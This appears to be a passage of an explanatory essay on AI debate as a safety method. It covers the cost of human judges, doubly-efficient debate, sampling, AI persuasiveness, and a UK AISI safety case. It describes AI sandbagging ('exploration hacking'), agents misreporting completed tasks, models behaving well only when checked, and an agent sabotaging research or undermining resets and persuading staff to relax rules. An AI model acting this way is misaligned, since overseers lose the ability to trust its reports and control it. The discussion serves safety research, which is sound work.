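An AI judge removes most of this cost. If people judged one in a hundred of the million debates, their 10,000 verdicts would take 2,500 hours and cost $45,000. An AI judge trained on those verdicts could decide the rest. Michael and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which people keep checking the AI judge as the debaters improve and the topics change.

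But debaters trained this way learn to please the AI judge, even where it differs from the people it imitates. Debate may also improve the AI judge's accuracy less than it improves theirs. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges that had no assigned beliefs, using the same debates about science and technology. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. A developer can't assume that debate helps a small AI judge, and would have to test each one on questions with known answers.

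### The honest debater's work

The 2018 debate about primes takes little of the judge's time, but Bob has to know the true counts. If he checks one number at a time, every extra round doubles his work. A debate of thirty rounds can cover about a billion numbers, and one of sixty rounds about a billion billion.

The original theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that an honest debater might then have to search through every possible solution to win, which no real system can do. The paper presents protocols that limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

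One of their examples is an AI system that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so every clause matters, but paying an expert to read the whole document for each round of training would be too expensive. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and an expert needs five minutes for each. Reading all of it takes 83 hours. In the simplest version of *doubly-efficient debate*:

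1. Alice writes out a complete check of the contract, clause by clause, with every judgment an expert would have to make.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the parts it relies on.
3. The expert checks only that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

If Alice has let a bad clause through, an honest Bob can find it by repeating her check, and the expert spends five minutes instead of 83 hours.

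The theorem covers any yes-or-no question that a fixed procedure can settle in *T* steps, where some steps ask for a human judgment and each such request is at most *l* characters long. There is then a debate in which

- the honest debater's work grows no faster than *T* log *T*,
- the judge's work grows no faster than *l* log *T*, and
- the number of human judgments is constant, however large *T* is.

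The honest debater always wins. If the contract grows from 1,000 clauses to 10,000, the upper limit on the honest debater's work rises about thirteenfold, while the expert still checks one step.

### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that a person with enough time could check the complete written argument. This excludes questions whose only known justification is too long to write down or depends on a hunch. It also excludes obfuscated arguments, because Bob must be able to find the faulty step by retracing Alice's work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that when he can't, the number of verdicts has to grow with the argument's fragility.

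The theorem also treats human judgment as the standard of correctness and assumes the debaters can predict it very accurately. If experts consistently misread a certain kind of clause, the protocol will reproduce their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions or the debaters can predict people only roughly.

People also disagree with one another, so a second theorem treats each judgment as a random draw from a population. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out one trial because its method was flawed. She must also predict what share of people would agree with that choice, say 75%. If Bob disputes this step, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The honest debater wins at least 60% of these debates, and repeating them makes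 the majority verdict more likely to be right.

This version works well only if small errors in the individual judgments have little effect on the conclusion. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *Kδ*. *K* can be as low as 1 for an average of many opinions, but it is much larger for the light with five switches, where flipping any one switch reverses the answer. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*².

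The number of human judgments doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it can still be huge. The published protocol takes 192 × (150*K*)² × log 100 samples of human opinion on the disputed step. With *K* = 1 and the natural logarithm, that is about 20 million, because the judge has to measure agreement to within about a sixth of a percentage point. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical version could use a much rougher measurement, with a weaker guarantee.

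### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's cost by the number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge must read. Suppose the answer depends on a computation with a million elementary logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob gives the position of a wrong result, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, the disputed result and its two inputs, for a total of 23. In general, a computation with *s* operations needs at most

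log₂ *s* + 3

bits. The paper concludes that around 20 are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. That figure is really the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input. For a computation with a billion billion operations, this method needs 63, which is still very few.

However, the number of bits a judge reads is a poor guide to how long judging takes, because a judge can read a single bit instantly but need an hour to understand what it stands for. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Alice may have to write out the entire computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two open questions: whether debates between real language models need as few checks, and whether the result still holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

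The two papers give good reason to think that the judge's work need not grow in proportion to the task. But the debaters still have to do their work, and cutting it is risky. If Bob has time to check only 900 of the 1,000 clauses, he will miss a single bad one 10% of the time. Training can also take longer. In the debates run by Kenton and colleagues, about half of each batch of training examples went to the critic, and the solver learned at a quarter of the usual rate, so it needed more time to reach its best accuracy.

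### Waiting for the verdict

Rounds add to the delay because each reply depends on the one before. If a person has to respond in every round and can do so only once a day, a thirty-round debate takes a month, even if each response takes a minute.

Debaters can often replace rounds with a longer written argument. In the dispute about primes, Alice could list every number up to a billion, say whether each is prime, and keep a running count. Bob would point to the first wrong line, and the judge would compare it with the line above. This takes one exchange instead of thirty, but Alice has to write a billion lines.

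Another way to save time is to bring in the judge only at the end, so that AI debaters can finish all their rounds in seconds or minutes. In their pilots, Michael and colleagues tried debates in which the judge asked no questions. Judges stayed confused about basic points, and debaters repeated the same arguments because they couldn't tell whether they had already won a point. The debates also often ended too early, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. The researchers therefore let judges take part in every round, which made the debates clearer but meant they had to fit a person's schedule.

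If a decision can't wait for the verdict, someone has to act without it. The buyer has to sign on Friday but won't learn until spring whether the crack has widened. Michael and colleagues cite a similar criticism of courts, that adversarial trials are so slow and expensive that defendants accept plea bargains against their own interests. They reply that long debates are much easier to run between AI systems than between people in a courtroom. AI systems do make the debaters' part easier, but a human judge still takes as long as before.

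### Debating only in training, or on a sample

The main reply to these costs is that developers don't have to hold a debate for every answer. They can use debates to train a system and then let it answer immediately. If the human verdicts for training cost $4.5 million and the system answers a billion questions, the judging costs less than half a cent per answer. Developers can also hold debates about a random sample of answers after release to check that the system still behaves well.

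The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate proposes using human verdicts only during training. Afterwards, the two AI systems, Alice and Bob, keep debating, and users receive Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. Users no longer have to wait for a person's verdict, but the debate still takes extra computation, and the method depends on Bob to point out flaws in Alice's answers.

When answers aren't debated as they are given, the system's good behaviour has to carry over from debated questions to undebated ones. There is some evidence that it can, because debate also made Kenton and colleagues' solver more accurate on problems it hadn't trained on. But those problems were a random half of the same collection, so the result is little evidence that a system trained on debates about mathematics would be honest about medicine. A system might also learn to recognise when a debate will follow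 and be careful only then. Choosing at random which answers to debate, after the system has given them, makes this harder.

A sample is also useful only if the occasional bad answer does limited harm. Suppose the developer debates 1% of answers and a debate always exposes a bad one. After *m* bad answers, the chance of having caught at least one is

1 − 0.99^*m*

If a random 1% of a system's answers are debated, and debates expose every bad answer they examine, the chance of catching at least one bad answer doesn't reach 95% until the system has given 299 of them. If debates expose only four in five of the bad answers they examine, it takes 373. For a system that suggests recipes, that may be acceptable, because the developer can find the fault and retrain the system before it does much damage.

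Very rare errors are also hard to find among false alarms. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad, and the judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad answers. In a sample of 10,000, the judge will on average reject nine of the ten bad answers and 999 good ones, so somebody has to investigate 1,008 answers to find the nine bad ones.

Sampling doesn't suit a single decision with very high stakes, such as whether to approve a new vaccine. Even if the answers are good on average, this one could be bad, and there may be no chance to correct it later. Such a decision can justify a full debate. Even a hundred hours of judging would cost only $1,800 at the rate used above, so the limits would be the deadline and the judge's reliability.

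An AI agent is harder to supervise when it acts faster than anyone can judge its actions. If an agent managing a company's computers takes one action per second, it will have taken 900 more by the time a judge has spent 15 minutes on the first. The company could let ordinary actions go ahead and hold back only those that nobody can undo, but it would need to recognise these in advance, which isn't always easy. For example, deleting an old backup can seem harmless if nobody knows that the newer one doesn't work.

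## Whether a debate that is safe enough would be used

Even if debate becomes quick, affordable and accurate enough for some purpose, people may still decide against it. Imagine a committee that runs a village hall and needs to know whether the roof will last another winter. Two AI systems debate the question, and the treasurer acts as judge. The debate could fail to convince in three ways:

- **The verdict stays near the judge's starting belief.** The treasurer began by giving the roof a 50% chance of lasting and ends at 55%.
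- **The people who must act don't trust the verdict.** The treasurer is now sure that the roof will fail, but the other members didn't follow the debate, and they have to approve the spending.
- **A rival method looks better.** A chatbot tells the committee in ten seconds that the roof is fine, and gives six reasons.

Better arguments might change the treasurer's mind, but they won't help members who never read them. Even if everyone trusts the debate's verdict, people may still use a chatbot instead because it is faster and sounds more certain.

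### When the verdict barely moves

A small change in the judge's belief can matter more to a decision than a large one. Suppose a roof repair costs £4,000 and prevents a collapse that would cost £40,000. The committee should pay for the repair if the chance of collapse is above 10%. If a debate lowers the treasurer's estimate from 60% to 20%, the committee should still repair the roof, but if it lowers the estimate from 12% to 8%, the committee should no longer do so.

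A verdict of 55% may also be correct, if the evidence is that evenly balanced. But the treasurer would also end near 50% in a debate that failed, like the one about the light with five switches. The committee can't tell which case it is in from a single verdict. It would have to know whether the treasurer is *calibrated*, meaning that about 55% of the claims she rates as 55% likely turn out to be true. One goal of debate research, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, is for the human judge to be calibrated enough to avoid serious mistakes.

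### Answering fewer questions more reliably

A cautious judge leaves a question open unless one side has made a very strong case. In an invented example with 1,000 questions, a cautious debate settles 400 and gets 95% of those right, which gives 380 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 600 open questions. A system that answers directly settles all 1,000 and gets 85% right, which gives 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones.

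Whether debate or direct answers are better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer counts as a gain of 1, each open question as 0, and each wrong answer as a loss of *c*, debate scores 380 − 20*c* and direct answers score 850 − 150*c*.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Cautious debate | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 700 |
| 3 | 320 | 400 |
| 5 | 280 | 100 |
| 10 | 180 | −650 |

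Direct answers and debate are equally useful when a wrong answer does about 3.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone preparing for a pub quiz should prefer direct answers. A pharmacist checking whether two medicines are safe together should prefer the debate, and phone a specialist about the questions it leaves open. If the follow-up call for each open question does half as much harm as a right answer does good, the break-even ratio rises to about 5.9.

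The comparison is a little unfair to direct answers, though. Suppose the direct answers were also right on 380 of the 400 questions that the debate settled. They would then be right on 470 of the other 600, or 78%. In that case, the debate would only have shown which answers deserved more trust, without making them more accurate. A direct system with reliable confidence estimates could do the same without an opponent, so a developer should also compare debate with a direct system that can decline to answer. Debate is worth adding only if it settles more questions at the same accuracy, or the same number more accurately.

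A debate can also be safe but too cautious to be useful. UK AISI expects prover-estimator debate to give no answer when a conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. If most of a developer's questions lead to such conclusions, the debates will leave most of them unanswered.

### People who did not follow the debate

The other committee members could read the debate themselves, but each would need to spend as much time on it as the treasurer did. If they read only the end, they may not understand the verdict. Suppose the dispute about the roof narrows to whether one bolt has rusted through. The treasurer climbs up, finds that it has, and decides the roof will fail.

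Narrowing the dispute saves the judge time, but it makes the verdict harder to explain to anyone else. A member who reads the last page learns only that a bolt is rusty. She can't see why that settles the question unless she knows why the other steps are treated as granted.

The members might instead trust the procedure because of its record. If the treasurer's last hundred debates about roofs had all turned out right, they wouldn't need to follow this one. But a record comes from questions whose answers somebody eventually learned, while debate is meant for questions that nobody can check.

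*Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a partial substitute called *sandwiching*, in which researchers test whether non-experts working with an AI can match experts, who already know the answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also suggests using research problems that people solved only after the AI's training data ends. The researchers know the solutions, but the AI can't have memorised them. Good results on both kinds of test would be a reason to trust debate on similar problems. They would be weaker evidence about problems that no expert can solve, because judges may make different mistakes there.

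### A persuasive adviser with no opponent

Most people who want an AI's opinion ask one system and read its reply. Debate has to compete with this single adviser, which can be extremely persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders.

In the first study, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, usually lasting about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

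The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Across the first two studies, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI's advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, which is usually the position of a judge in AI debate.

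Hackenburg's team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a final study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

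Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion on issues without agreed answers, so the results don't show whether the AI would have been as persuasive for a falsehood. They do show how persuasive a single AI can be, which a user would give up by switching to debate. In a debate, two persuasive systems argue for opposite answers, and the user may end up less sure than after talking to either one alone. That won't feel like better service, though it can be the better outcome, since a confident user may be wrong.

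The results also suggest that a human expert would be a poor opponent for an AI adviser, because an expert who needs a minute and a half to write 54 words can't answer 294 words of claims before the next 294 arrive. This is a guess about debate, since nobody in the study had to rebut the AI in front of the same reader. If it is right, a second AI would probably be a better opponent, and limits on length, like the one in Google DeepMind's training experiment, would probably help. But a company that imposed such a limit would be selling shorter and less convincing answers than its competitors.

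Debate may also have to leave out some of what the system has learned. Suppose an AI has discovered a better theory of physics that it can't explain to any human judge. Its developer could still use debate to establish where the old theory is reliable, just as people knew the range of speeds and sizes over which they had tested Newton's laws long before they had a replacement. The system would answer questions within those limits and decline the rest. This restriction wouldn't hurt an engineering firm that builds ordinary bridges, but it could ruin a company whose competitor lets its own system use the new theory.

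### What a developer would have to show

A company that wants to use debate for its own research doesn't have to please the public, and its researchers can go back to working by hand when a debate is inconclusive. But it needs good reason to trust the verdicts. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK AISI sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as the agent writing a paper with false results.

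The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours on a problem that would take people one or two weeks, and then send back a paper. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest, which here means that its answers are mostly correct.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while the company is using it.
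4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

The developer has to show that the debaters are good at debate, meaning that neither could score much higher by arguing differently. It isn't enough for the scores to stop rising, because a debater may be deliberately holding back some winning arguments, which is called *exploration hacking*.

UK AISI does not yet know how to rule out that a debater is holding back, but has some ideas. A developer could freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. But the opponent might be holding back too, especially if it is a copy of the same model. Another idea is to have a trusted model write many arguments and see whether any would have won more reward. That gives a minimum for what an honest debater should achieve.

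Critics of the sketch think this asks for too much. Suppose an AI knows a password of eight random letters, and the judge would reward it for revealing the password. There are about 209 billion possibilities, so the AI would almost never produce the right one by chance during training. To be certain of getting it, the developer would need an AI willing to share what it knows, and making an AI willing is much of the problem debate was supposed to solve. This objection is strongest for secrets that are hard to guess. Many flaws in research papers are easier to find, and an honest AI critic could stumble on them during training.

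More research bears on the "mostly honest" claim than on any of the others. The theorem about prover-estimator debate supports it for arguments that aren't too sensitive to small errors, but the sketch has no evidence that research questions usually have such arguments. The judges must also be free of large systematic errors. Debate has made human judges more accurate in several experiments, but those judges weren't reviewing research.

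To keep the agent honest in use, the developer would continue holding debates about its work and training it on the verdicts. If the agent started to behave differently after release, this training would correct it. The developer would have to show that the retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the agent, and would also give up the main saving from using debate only in training.

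How many errors the company can tolerate depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and would need 30 bad actions to produce a convincing false paper. It will take ten bad actions on average. If they occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in the same run is less than one in a million.

But an agent could also have an error rate of 1% by behaving perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth. The developer would have to show that the errors don't cluster like this. In the sketch, the developer resets the data centre after each run so that the agent can't spread its sabotage over several. But the agent might interfere with the reset, or persuade someone at the company to relax the rules. One of the sketch's writers has agreed that this claim is its weakest part. The donation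 results make the worry about persuasion harder to dismiss.

UK AISI says its argument could become compelling if researchers solved the open problems it identifies. Even then, the argument would cover only settings where a few errors do limited damage. If a single wrong action could be catastrophic, continued training comes too late to prevent the harm, and the developer needs some other assurance that the agent behaves the same way outside training.

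### Evidence that can all fail together

Checking one paper is easier than deciding from many papers whether the next AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at UK AISI, doubt that existing versions of debate can handle the larger question. They consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research on making their successors safe. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely it is that the next system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. They worry that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

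Training rewards agents for work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Current systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed impossible programming tasks in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors, but more capable agents may make errors that no reviewer recognises, and they will produce much more research to review.

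A debate about each paper could catch some of these errors, but breaking the question into parts doesn't remove the need for judgement. Somebody still has to decide, for example, how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one, and experts may disagree. The method is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in this kind of research.

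The other difficulty arises when the judge recombines the parts. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If those chances are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and every study would miss the danger if it were. Then the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. The 20% figure for each study can still be correct, so debating any one study may reveal no error.

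Prover-estimator debate requires the estimator to say how subclaims depend on one another, but Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing protocol deals with the problem satisfactorily. The example of the ten studies suggests why. The judge would have to assess a claim about how all ten studies might fail together, and there may be no small fact that settles it. A debater who knows about the shared theory can point it out, but debaters trained in the same way may share the assumption themselves and never question it.

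The main alternative is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that they do equally well on the rest. That would take fewer resources than debate. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that to find out whether the agents do equally well, the developer would have to evaluate their work on the tasks that people can't check. They suggest using debate or a similar method for this. Debate might then be useful as an occasional test of another method, even if nobody trained a system with it.

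### What institutes and developers are doing with it

UK AISI's alignment team has built one of its research agendas around the gaps in the debate safety case. The agenda includes better protocols, tests of human judges and ways to detect exploration hacking. The team noted in 2025 that most earlier experiments had used a single collection of reading questions and simple debates with few levels. Google DeepMind has since trained a solver and a critic against each other on competition mathematics. These projects show serious interest in debate, but not whether any company has used it to train a model that it released.

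Developers may not need to know in advance whether debate can compete. In a discussion of *The AI Debate Debate*, one participant argues that if running debates isn't dangerous in itself, people are unlikely to become so pessimistic that they never try it. Small experiments and theoretical arguments about its usefulness would then matter less, because developers could find out by trying it. This is reasonable for a developer choosing a tool for ordinary work. It is less reassuring if people rely on debate to make a dangerous system safe, because they might build the system before discovering that debate doesn't work.

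### Whether partial safety encourages more risk

Some researchers think that even trying debate could be harmful because of *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. They raised this concern in 2024, when Google DeepMind's safety team described its recent work, including its research on debate. If debate removes the problems that developers can see and leaves the ones they can't, it may lower their estimate of the danger much more than it lowers the actual danger.

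An invented example shows how this could make things worse. Suppose releasing a powerful system without debate has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and debate lowers that to 6%. A company that would have released one system anyway is now safer. But if debate makes the company confident enough to release two, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.94² ≈ 11.6%

which is higher than before. The company breaks even at about 1.7 times as many releases. More releases are only one form that the extra risk could take. A company might also trust its systems with unfamiliar tasks, or governments might stop pressing for stricter rules.

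Defenders of debate research answer that the same argument would count against safety features in other fields. Engineers in those fields rarely considered risk compensation, and their work still reduced the total harm. The defenders also expect that companies would develop more capable systems at nearly the same speed if every project on building safe AI stopped, so they doubt that the extra confidence from debate changes much.

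The critics reply that cars are a poor comparison because engineers understand cars and learn from crashes, whereas developers can build an AI system without understanding it and might not survive the first serious failure. The critics are also thinking of careful but slightly overconfident decision-makers, not companies that would be reckless in any case. These decision-makers might hold back if they saw no plausible safety method and go ahead if they saw one, and they could take the number of safety teams working on debate as a sign that experts consider it sufficient.

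The critics and defenders also disagree about alternatives. The critics would put more effort into methods that aim for something close to a guarantee, partly because failing to find one would show how serious the problem is. One defender thought much stronger measures were unrealistic, and put the chance of a complete ban on research into the most advanced AI below 5%. A critic didn't think such estimates were foolish. The two disagreed more about how badly the world needs stronger measures than about how likely it is to get them.

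Neither side measured how developers respond to a new safety method, so the size of the effect is a guess. The defenders' case seems stronger for research that openly reports where debate fails. Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the four people who wrote UK AISI's sketch, say that debate may not work for overall safety assessments. A decision-maker who reads both papers has little reason to think the problem is solved. The critics' case would be stronger if a company announced that its system had passed a debate but published nothing about the questions the debate left open.

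Developers could also test for overconfidence directly. They could train an AI to slip errors into research, ask judges how many of the errors they expect to catch, and then have other systems debate the results. If judges expected to catch 90% and caught 60%, the difference would show how much false confidence debate had created. But critics worry most about kinds of sabotage that nobody has thought of, which such a test can't include.
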